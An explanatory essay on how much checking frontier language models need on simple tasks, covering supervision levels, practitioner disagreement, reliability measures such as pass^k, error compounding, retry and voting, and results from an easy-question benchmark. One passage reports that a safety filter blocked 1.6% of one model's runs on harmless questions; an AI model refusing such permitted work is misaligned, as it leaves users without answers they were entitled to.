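# How much supervision frontier language models need on simple tasks: the disagreement and the evidence

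## What the disagreement is about

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, and now usually images, and produce text in response to requests. Frontier models are the most capable ones available at a given date. In late 2026 these are the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A person can ask such a model a question and read the answer, or can run it as an agent, which uses tools such as files, email or a web browser to act over several steps. For example, an agent might open a message, look up an order, change a record and write a reply.

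Much of what people give frontier language models is routine work, such as sorting an inbox, reading figures off a chart, or writing a short piece of ordinary code. People disagree about whether anyone needs to check the results. Some experienced users have stopped checking, while others with the same models and as much practice check everything. The disagreement is partly about how good the models are, and it arises partly because "simple" and "supervision" can each mean several things.

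### What makes a task simple

A task can be simple because it takes a person little time, because it needs no special training, or because anyone can easily tell whether the result is right. Often all three are true of the same task, so people switch between these meanings without noticing.

A task can be simple in one sense and difficult in another. Writing a small piece of web code that runs a database query and returns the results in a standard format is a chore for a professional developer. But the developer Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, remarks that his exchanges with coding agents would be "moon language" to most people. Searching ten years of a club's minutes for every mention of the roof needs no training, but it takes days, and the only sure way to check the answer is to read the minutes again. A mathematical proof can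 take specialists years, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind.

Even on very short tasks, checking a model's answer may take as much work as doing the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that people find easy, includes one about how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Most people can answer it in about a minute, but checking the answer also means counting the mugs, so it takes just as much work. The essay *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) makes the broader point that verification is sometimes easier than the work itself and sometimes much harder.

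A simple task is most usefully defined as one that most people without special training, or any competent worker in the job, can do in minutes. The definition doesn't require the task to be easy to check, because that would settle half of the dispute by definition.

### Levels of supervision

Supervision is any check on a model's work, by a person or by software. It comes in degrees. Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer emails from customers who want their money back. From most to least supervision, the shop can do the following:

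- Approve every action. The agent proposes a $40 refund and waits until an employee agrees. The employee can stop a mistake before it happens, at the price of constant interruption.
- Review every output. The agent works through the whole case and an employee reads the result. If that happens before the refund goes out, the employee can still block it, but steps along the way, such as a change to the customer's record, have already taken place.
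- Check a sample. An employee looks at one case in fifty, say. This gives the shop an estimate of how often the agent goes wrong and leaves most of the individual errors where they are. A vendor's guide, SAS's *The need for AI safeguards with human in the loop systems* (2025), describes a version that pauses randomly chosen runs for quality control.
- Check only on an alarm. Refunds above $200 go to an employee and everything else goes through. This spares people a lot of tedious approvals, but a $60 refund to the wrong customer sets off no alarm.
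- Check nothing. The shop hears about errors from its customers, if it hears about them at all.

The levels are only roughly ordered, and real arrangements mix them. SAS also describes parallel review, in which the system keeps working while it waits for a person's approval, so an urgent mistake may take effect before the person sees it. Software can do the checking at any of these levels. People who say they ship work "without review" often mean that no human reads it, even though automatic tests check every piece. Those tests are still a form of supervision, sometimes an extensive one.

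### Three positions

Willison is a good representative of the view that models can already take over common, low-level tasks, partly because he holds it somewhat reluctantly. A software engineer with 25 years of experience, he used to distinguish firmly between "vibe coding", where nobody looks at the code, and professional work with agents. By May 2026 he had stopped reviewing every line, even in software that other people depend on. If you ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a database query of the kind described above, he wrote, "it's just going to do it right". He compares the agent to another team in a large company. When that team hands over an image-resizing service, he reads the instructions and uses it, and he looks at the code only if something breaks.

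The comparison bothers him, though, because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each time the agent succeeds unwatched, he becomes more likely to trust it when it fails. This is an example of "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of a shortcut because nothing has gone wrong yet.

The engineer Dan Luu is less worried. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, he says he is very comfortable shipping code that no human has reviewed, because he spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a chip company that did no code review by default and released very few serious bugs. Centaur also kept about a thousand machines generating and running tests around the clock, so Luu is arguing for replacing human checks with automatic ones, which is much narrower than arguing for trusting the model. Claims outside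 programming can be bolder. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whose agent organized his files, drafted project plans and booked his travel overnight.

Three days before Willison's post, the developer Meiklejohn (2026), also working with Claude, came to the opposite conclusion in *Babysitting the Agent*. He was building a social app for live music. Whenever the agent broke something, he wrote a guardrail, an automatic rule that blocks that mistake from then on. Each guardrail worked, but the next failure took a form that no rule covered, and he found it by opening the app and clicking around. "The agent does the typing. I do the checking," he wrote. His complaint implies that automatic checks catch only the failures someone has thought of, so if failures keep taking new forms, a person has to look at every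 output.

Moses (2026), in *AI Is More Confident Than Ever. That Doesn't Mean It's More Reliable*, turns this into a general rule, arguing that AI systems answer any query with confidence. Moses runs a company that sells data monitoring, which is a reason for some caution. The computer scientist Cal Newport agrees that people should review agents' code carefully, since it looks reasonable and can hide serious bugs. But the engineer whose story he tells in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* admitted that such review is hard and easy to skip. People required to review every output may therefore, after some weeks, only glance at each one.

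Willison and Meiklejohn may contradict each other less than it seems, because they were judging different work and had different means of checking it. Willison's example is a small component whose correct behavior an automatic test can verify. Some of Meiklejohn's worst failures were things like cards on a page that did nothing when tapped. His tests had missed these failures, but anyone using the page would notice them at once.

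A third group starts from roughly that point and says the right amount of supervision depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone can detect it. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor at Stanford and cofounder of AI21 Labs, told Goldman that agents are fine for work that is "fairly simple and fairly low-stakes with high tolerance for error". He thinks that for critical business processes, the effort of making agents reliable often outweighs the benefit. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant in the same article, sorts her clients' tasks into those to delegate fully, those to review quickly and those to leave to people. In *Trusting an Agent Beyond Your Expertise*, Eisele (2026) says users should consider how well they know the task, how far the damage from a mistake would spread, whether they could undo it and who else relies on the system.

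In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend that people demand more reliability from an agent the more autonomy it has. A person approves a coding assistant's output and can catch errors before it takes effect, whereas a customer-service chatbot's output takes effect without that review. They write that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

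Some developers already organize their work this way. In an October blog post, Willison (2026) quoted three people describing how the Claude Code team reviews code. They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, human or automatic, is the right one to catch it. They consider it imprecise to ask whether a human has read the change.

The principle that supervision should depend on the stakes is hard to object to, but it doesn't settle how much supervision a task needs. Willison and Meiklejohn could both accept it without changing how they work. To decide whether to approve each refund or check one in fifty, the shop has to know how often the agent errs and what an error costs.

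### Why strong models fail at easy things

Language models can succeed at some very demanding tasks and fail at some trivial ones, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier." A manager who has seen an accountant untangle a merger usually doesn't check the accountant's addition, but a model's good work on a hard task does not give the same assurance about easy ones. Kelly and colleagues point to formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and to a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central problem of number theory, in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Yet several models from different companies fail their question about the coffee mugs.

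Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers they examined were errors of visual perception. Extra reasoning helped models much more with text and symbols than with pictures. People showed nearly the opposite pattern and found the pictures easiest.

Because a proof is text, a model can write out the steps, review them and try another route, and a proof checker can confirm whether the argument holds. *Current Limitations of LLMs* cites easy verification as one reason for the rapid progress in fields like mathematics.

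A picture takes a different path through the model. A visual encoder turns the image into long lists of numbers, and a language component turns those numbers into words. Two studies trace the miscount to the step between them. For *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the number of objects from the internal activity of four openly available models. Their results suggest that the correct count is often present inside a model that gives the wrong answer. Accuracy rose when the researchers pushed the internal activity toward the correct count and fell when they pushed it in random directions, which is evidence that the probes had found something that affects the answer. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. The encoder's output distinguished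 quantities far larger than any in the training images, but the language component still produced the wrong number.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to frontier models. El-Shangiti and colleagues used small models and mostly pictures of separate objects on a white background. Real mugs can hide parts of one another, and Kelly and colleagues list partly hidden objects as a recurring cause of error. In those cases, the errors may well start with perception.

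Success on hard tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on easy ones, which partly supports Meiklejohn's caution. If the weak spots stay the same from one model to the next, users can learn that counts from photographs need checking and simple database queries do not. The case for checking everything is strong only if users cannot tell in advance where the weak spots are, or if these change with each new model.

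### Which parts of the dispute are factual

Three facts about a given kind of task would settle a lot: how often a model fails at it, how bad the failures are, and how many of them a review would catch. All three are measurable, at least in principle. Rabanser and colleagues treat frequency and severity as separate quantities and multiply them:

risk = P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

The risk depends on the probability that an agent breaks a rule, for instance by refunding the wrong amount, and on the expected severity of the breach when one occurs. The overall reliability score excludes this risk because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise have a good average.

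People also disagree about how much loss is acceptable, and better measurement will not settle that. The company Spawn lets a swarm of agents develop and ship a multiplayer game autonomously, and it can undo a broken change in 30 seconds. Willison thought the method seemed to be working surprisingly well for a game, but found it hard to imagine using it for software where mistakes do more harm. A bank could reasonably refuse to let the same agents ship its software autonomously, even if their failure rate were the same. One can write a rule for weighing the burden of a check against the errors it prevents, but someone must first decide how bad those errors are.

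In practice people mix the two kinds of question. Luu often hears that shipping code without human review is too risky for a product with millions of users. This sounds like a value judgment, but Luu treats it as a factual claim. He replies that the teams who say this mostly rely on human review and, by his estimate, release bugs at a vastly higher rate than the chip company Centaur did without it. He is generalizing from one unusual company and may be wrong about the typical software firm. Still, the objection depends on human review being the safer process, and one can test whether it is.

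People just as often mistake concerns about accountability for concerns about error rates. A lower error rate would not remove Willison's unease about accountability, for example. Someone who thinks a person must answer for work that affects others will want a person to sign off on it, however good the model is.

The two camps also fear different losses, so they could agree on every failure rate and still choose different levels of supervision. In June Willison (2026) quoted the engineer Charity Majors, who thinks that AI enthusiasts and skeptics are both right about the danger they see. Enthusiasts fear that a slower company will go out of business, while skeptics fear systems that nobody understands any more and that become steadily less reliable. Majors adds that no natural feedback loop connects the two groups, even though they often work on the same team.

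## How an error rate becomes a need for supervision

Suppose the shop finds that its refund agent handles 98% of cases correctly. The shop can't tell from this figure alone whether an employee should read every case. That also depends on whether the failures cluster in particular kinds of cases, how many steps a case takes, how much harm a failure does, and whether a second attempt would go better.

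### Scoring repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Say an agent completes a given task with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. Researchers then use three measures:

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If pass@1 on a task is 90%, pass@10 is practically 100% and pass^10 is 35%. A benchmark computes each measure for each task and then averages over the tasks.

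*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because pass@k suits such work poorly. Pass@k requires only one success in k attempts, which is enough when a model writes code and an automatic test can pick out the attempt that works. In customer service, each attempt at the same request serves a different customer, so pass^k requires all k to succeed.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate these measures from n runs, of which c succeed. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates are:

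pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Kelly and colleagues ran each of their easy questions six times and used k = 4. If a model gets five of the six runs right on a question, its pass@1 is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include a success. But its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the failed run.

These formulas assume that every attempt starts from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this is true only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Researchers can easily ensure this in a test by resetting the database, but it is much harder once an agent has sent an email.

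### What a 90% average can hide

Two hypothetical agents do work spread evenly over ten types of task, and each gets 90% of it right. The patchy agent always succeeds at nine types and always fails at the tenth, while the erratic agent succeeds 90% of the time at every type. Both have a pass@1 of 90%, but over ten runs the patchy agent's pass^10 is 90% and the erratic agent's is 35%.

The patchy agent is much easier to supervise. Once its owner knows which type of task it fails at, a person can take over that type and leave the other nine to the agent. The erratic agent's failures can't be predicted from the type of task, so its owner has to check everything or accept the errors. Reliable confidence estimates would let even this owner review only the doubtful cases. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score agents on whether their stated confidence matches their success rate and whether it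 separates successes from failures.

Real models show both patterns. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 was close to its limit on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

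Repeated benchmark runs can show whether an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in certain ones. If an agent averages 90% and its attempts at each task are independent, its pass^10 must lie between 35%, when all tasks are equally risky, and 90%, when every task either always works or never does. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes using the gap above the lower figure as a quick check for hidden differences in risk between tasks.

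The average also depends on the user's mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time at one task and 80% of the time at another. A user whose work is three quarters the harder task sees a success rate of 35%. If the proportions were reversed, the same agent would succeed 65% of the time. Two people can therefore accurately report very different experiences of the same model.

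### How errors compound

An agent that has to get many steps right will fail more often than its error rate per step suggests. If each step succeeds independently with probability q and one bad step ruins the task, the chance of completing m steps is q^m. At 99% per step, that is about 82% over 20 steps and 37% over 100. To finish 20 steps 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, which is about one failure in 2,000 steps.

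Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes do better than this, but the basic pattern still appears in tests. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curves for how success falls with the number of steps, and the curve implied by a fixed risk per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the remaining cases, some strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then dropped sharply. A user who knows where that drop comes can leave shorter tasks unsupervised, whereas under a fixed risk per step, every added step lowers reliability.

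The calculation can also be too optimistic, because a step may get harder when it belongs to a longer task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, where each step multiplies the last result by one number from a list and adds another. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of 24 steps and chains of 48 that began with the same 24. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the chain continued. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, tested with chains of 48 and 96 steps.

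Much of the difficulty came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (small chunks of text). These were small models on an artificial task, and frontier agents may behave differently. But calculating the error rate for long jobs from the rate on short ones assumes that the steps stay equally hard, which was not true here.

In the same experiment, when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the second half as a fresh task, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task. Checking a long job halfway and restarting from a verified result may therefore prevent errors as well as catch them.

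### When review pays

Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities: the error rate, the share of errors that the review catches, the loss from each error, and the cost of a review. A review saves money on average if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of a review

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its tasks wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and each review costs $1, which is roughly two minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour. Over a thousand tasks, the reviews cost $1,000 and the reviewer catches 14 of the agent's 20 errors. The reviews save money if those 14 errors would have cost more than $1,000 in total, or about $71 each.

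Two users of the same model can rightly make opposite choices about whether to review its output. If a user values the annoyance of a mislabeled photo at $5, reviewing a thousand photos costs $1,000 and saves $70. If a wrong invoice costs a supplier $500, reviewing a thousand invoices also costs $1,000 but saves $7,000. The supplier still loses $3,000 to the six errors the reviewer misses, which may be a reason to look for a better check.

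As models improve, the threshold rises. With an error rate of 0.2% and everything else the same, review pays only if an error would cost more than about $714. Some people who care about errors as much as before may have stopped checking because their potential loss is now below the threshold. A cheaper check lowers the threshold. Even at the original 2% error rate, an automatic test that costs one cent per task and catches 70% of errors pays if an error would cost more than 71 cents.

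Under the same rule, whether review is worth the money also depends on whether the agent is patchy or erratic. Suppose both agents have a 10% error rate, each error costs $10, and reviews still cost $1 each and catch 70% of errors. Over 100 tasks, the patchy agent's owner reviews only the ten tasks of the bad type, spending $10 to save $70. The erratic agent's owner has to review all 100, spending $100 to save the same $70, so the reviews cost more than they save.

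The formula leaves out false alarms and the effort of fixing caught errors, and it applies only if the review happens before the damage does. The 70% is an illustration, and the share of errors that real reviewers catch has to be measured.

The loss per error is probably the hardest number to estimate, because a few disasters can dominate it. If 999 errors in a thousand cost $20 each and the last one costs $100,000, the average loss is about $120. That is well above the $71 threshold, so review is worth the money, provided the reviewer is as good at catching the disaster as the small errors. But a user who has seen only 50 errors has most likely seen only the $20 kind and will conclude that checking is a waste of money. Someone whom the disaster would bankrupt may want to review even when the average loss is below the threshold.

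### The half-life model

So far the error rate has been a given. Toby Ord of Oxford proposed a way to estimate it from the length of a task. METR summarizes an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then decays with length in the way a radioactive material decays with time, and the 50% time horizon is the half-life, h:

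chance of success at length t = 0.5^(t / h)

length at success rate p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest estimates, which reach 27 hours for public models. With a half-life of 27 hours, the formula gives an 80% success rate on tasks of about 8.7 hours. An agent that completes tasks of more than three working days half the time would thus be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

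The model makes several strong assumptions. It assumes that every part of a task must succeed, that the parts fail independently, and that there is no recovery from earlier mistakes. It also assumes that an hour of human work carries the same risk in every task. Finally, the tasks it is applied to must resemble the ones behind the measurement, which were mostly software tasks that a computer can score. Ord acknowledged this last limit and noted that language models fail at some things people do very quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning. We therefore can't use a half-life measured on code to work out the error rate for counting mugs.

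Even for software, the model seems to overestimate success on short tasks. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study whose data Ord used, found that it was between a quarter and a sixth.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the risk of failure per minute can rise or fall during a task. The risk falls if the parameter k is below 1, and the estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, an agent with falling risk does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than one with constant risk. The table applies both curves to a 27-hour horizon; the last column assumes that k = 0.6 still holds for current models.

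| Success rate | Task length, constant risk | Task length, falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Simple tasks take minutes, the range where the curves differ most. On a five-minute task, the failure rate is about 0.2% on the constant-risk curve and about 2% on the falling-risk curve. A $1 review that catches 70% of errors would be worth its price if an error costs more than roughly $670 on the constant-risk curve, or $67 on the falling-risk curve. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

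It is also doubtful that the risk really falls during a task. Suppose the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task, but high for some tasks and low for others. Nearly all the successes on long tasks then come from the low-risk kind, so the average risk seems to fall with length even though it doesn't fall within any task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proved that the success curve alone can't rule it out.

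Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether failures come from differences in task difficulty or from luck, since runs tend to agree more in the first case. Zhao reports that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao's own analysis of such runs found no evidence that the risk of failure declines within a task, but it assumes that steps stay equally hard as tasks get longer, and that assumption failed in the arithmetic experiment.

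What a user should check depends on why short tasks fail. If a few of them fail reliably, the user can find those and watch them. That won't work if any short task can fail early by chance. The agreement between runs favors the first explanation, at least for METR's tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to doubt the 23-minute figure. They reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the difficulty of a task for AI hardly changed as the time a human needs for it rose from 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, giving an agent shorter tasks would barely improve its reliability, whatever the formula predicts.

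### When another attempt helps

The patchy and the erratic agent need different remedies. If the erratic agent makes three independent attempts at a task, the chance that all of them fail is one in a thousand. The patchy agent fails at its tenth type of task however often it tries. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, recorded both kinds of failure in a single model, GLM-5.3-Flash. In one class of 48 tasks, the model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% and all three times on 31%, so retrying helped with a fair number. It failed every attempt at the 18 tasks in another class.

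Retries raise reliability only if there is a way to recognize a success. For code, that is usually an automatic test, and the quality of the test limits the result. Suppose the erratic agent retries until a test accepts its work, and the test accepts all correct results and 30% of wrong ones. On each attempt, 90% of results are correct and accepted, 3% are wrong and accepted, and 7% are rejected and retried. About 3.2% of accepted results are wrong, and more retries won't lower that share. If the test always misses a particular mistake, such as a card on a page that does nothing when tapped, every result with that mistake gets through.

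Retrying can also add costs that a benchmark may not count. An agent that issues a refund, gets an error message and tries again may pay the customer twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring the total cost per success, including failed attempts, recovery and human review. By this measure, an agent with a low price per attempt could be expensive if it needs three attempts and a reviewer.

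When no test is available, people often let the model answer several times and take the most common answer. If each answer is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can work even for a model with 30% accuracy, if its correct answers agree and its wrong answers differ from one another. On a set of school math problems, voting over 40 answers raised the score of PaLM, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

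Voting lowers accuracy when the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model shown four mugs counts four 40% of the time and five 60% of the time. A majority vote of three answers is right only 35% of the time, and adding more votes lowers accuracy further. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this effect in small models on hard science questions.

Even when voting helps, shared mistakes limit the gain. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies competition mathematics, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes N attempts are worth when their errors have an average correlation ρ:

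effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and even a million would be equivalent to no more than about 3.3. Prompting for a different strategy on each attempt did not fix this in the study.

Frontier models also repeat mistakes across runs, and a majority vote doesn't correct these. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about video clips, slightly below the 78.5% for a single run. The runs made some of the same mistakes, such as counting one person twice when that person appeared in two shots.

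Asking different companies' models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The comparison understates the value of voting a little, because the weaker models also had a vote and a user may not know in advance which model is best.

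Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of the same open model with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the model was wrong less often, but two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. These effects roughly canceled out, so voting corrected about the same share of the model's errors with reasoning on or off on the main set of math problems.

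Some systems send a case to a person or another model when the attempts differ, instead of taking a vote. This catches errors that vary between attempts but misses those that the attempts share. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which a detector of this type scored 0.88 on errors that varied from one answer to the next and 0.46 on errors that were the same every time, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Catching a repeated error takes a check that can fail in a different way from the model, such as looking up the order in the database or having a person count the mugs.

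## Tests on questions that people find easy

Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests whether frontier models get questions right every time when most people can answer them in a minute or so. Most benchmarks instead get harder as models improve, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. The exam's results are some of the most direct evidence on how current models handle simple tasks, but the way the researchers picked the questions limits what we can conclude from the failure rates.

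### Choosing the questions

Kelly and colleagues began with posts on X and Reddit that showed newly released models making elementary mistakes. From these and other examples they listed 23 skills, such as reversing a string of letters, counting objects or reading a simple chart, and wrote new questions for each. Each question had to test a single skill, require no expertise, and be so easy that it would seem absurd for a frontier model to fail it. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each candidate question four times, and kept the question only if at least one model failed it at least once.

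They then wrote four variants of each question, changing names, the order of clauses or the look of a picture while trying to keep the difficulty the same. For example, one set of questions shows words in colored letters. The original asks for the color of the second letter in every word, and one variant asks for the color of every vowel. For each variant, too, at least one of the seven models then on the panel had to answer incorrectly.

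Four people answered each original question with pen and paper, without a calculator or a search engine. A family, meaning an original question and its variants, stayed in the test only if at least three of the four people were right. The researchers then audited the families for ambiguous questions, faulty variants and wrong reference answers, removed 115 of them, and cut one variant from each of the rest. The final test has 136 families of four questions, or 544 questions, of which 316 come with a picture and 228 are text only.

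Eighteen models answered every question six times, without search, code or other tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each answer with the reference. Claude Fable 5.2 later audited the answers marked wrong and judged about 3% of them possibly correct or at least defensible, so grading mistakes explain little of the results below.

### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

The main score is family pass^4. The researchers estimate pass^4 for each question and multiply the estimates for the four questions in a family:

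family pass^4 = pass^4(question 1) × pass^4(question 2) × pass^4(question 3) × pass^4(question 4)

The result is the chance that a model gives 16 correct answers out of 16, which is a severe standard. A model that gets 23 of its 24 runs in a family right has a single-run success rate of 96%, but its family pass^4 is only 33%, because that is the pass^4 of the question with the failure.

The table gives results for seven of the 18 models, each at its highest reasoning setting. The last two columns show family pass^4 for two of the test's four broad categories.

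| Model | One try | 16 out of 16 | 16 out of 16, math and symbols | 16 out of 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
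| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.6 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on a single try and 29.4 points higher when all 16 out of 16 must be correct. Much of the increase occurs because a whole family counts as failed after one failure in 16. The rule for when review is worthwhile uses the single-try error rate, which is 8.8% for Opus 5.5, about four times Astra's 2.2%. The family score matters more to someone who wants to hand over a whole kind of question and stop checking the answers.

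A safety filter blocked 1.6% of Opus 5.5's runs. Kelly and colleagues count these refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. If the refusals had counted as correct, the model's family score would have been 67.4%. Counting them as failures seems fair to users, though a refusal is easy to notice.

### Pictures, text and reasoning

The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families and between 64% and 89% on families with pictures. Of all the models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest gap between the two, at 8 points, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest, at 46 points.

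Astra scored 98.3% on math and symbols, with one wrong answer in 960 runs. At least one model had failed each of those questions earlier in the year. This result supports the claim that a frontier model can work unchecked on short tasks of this kind, provided it has time to reason, since Astra scored 57.2% at its low reasoning setting.

Extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with math and symbols. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on math and symbols from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The effect also varies between models. Gemini 4 Neon's overall score was about the same at both settings, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. Two people who use the same model at different settings may therefore disagree about whether it needs checking, and both may be describing their experience accurately.

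Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, partly because 58% of the questions have pictures. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). These labels are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned them after reading one failed answer for each model and question. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labeling and assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

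In about 40% of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. "Five mugs" looks just as plausible as "four mugs", so a reviewer who only skims the answers would miss the error. Hedging might be a warning sign. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But the researchers didn't label the correct answers for hedging, so the models may hedge just as often when they are right.

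### Repeatable and occasional failures

Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from patchy failures, where a model got a question wrong in all six runs, and about half comes from erratic failures, where it got a question wrong in only some of them.

Astra, the best model, is much closer to the patchy type. It scored 97.9% when one success in four attempts was enough and 97.5% when all four had to succeed. These figures imply that it failed about 11 questions on every attempt and very few on only some attempts. At low effort it scored the same 97.9% by the lenient measure but only 90.7% by the strict one. More reasoning removed most of the occasional failures but left the repeatable ones, which a user can't fix by asking again.

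Failures concentrated in certain areas are easier to supervise only if someone can recognize those areas, and here the areas are very small. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the four-question families with any failure had failures in only one question, and the model solved the other three in all six runs. Failing one question only slightly raised the chance of failing others in the same family. A user who has seen a model count the mugs correctly in three photographs therefore has limited assurance about the fourth.

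Broader categories are a better guide to which answers to check. A user of Claude Opus 5.5 could reasonably check answers about pictures before answers about text. For Astra, the difference between the two is small enough that the category would help less.

### What the failure rates can be compared with

The percentages do not describe ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues discarded questions that every model on the panel answered correctly in every run, leaving only suspected weak spots. The failure rates would probably be lower on a random sample of equally short and simple questions. Everyday requests can also be longer and vaguer, and they may come with tools, so we can't tell from this test whether models fail more or less often in ordinary use.

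The filter selected for the panel's mistakes, so comparing old and new models is unfair to panel models such as GPT-5.5. It did not select for the mistakes of 16 of the 18 models, because they came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better reference point because it is from the previous generation but was not on the panel. Its family score was 54.2%, against 92.4% for Astra. On these questions, at least, checking everything made sense with the previous generation of models but may no longer make sense.

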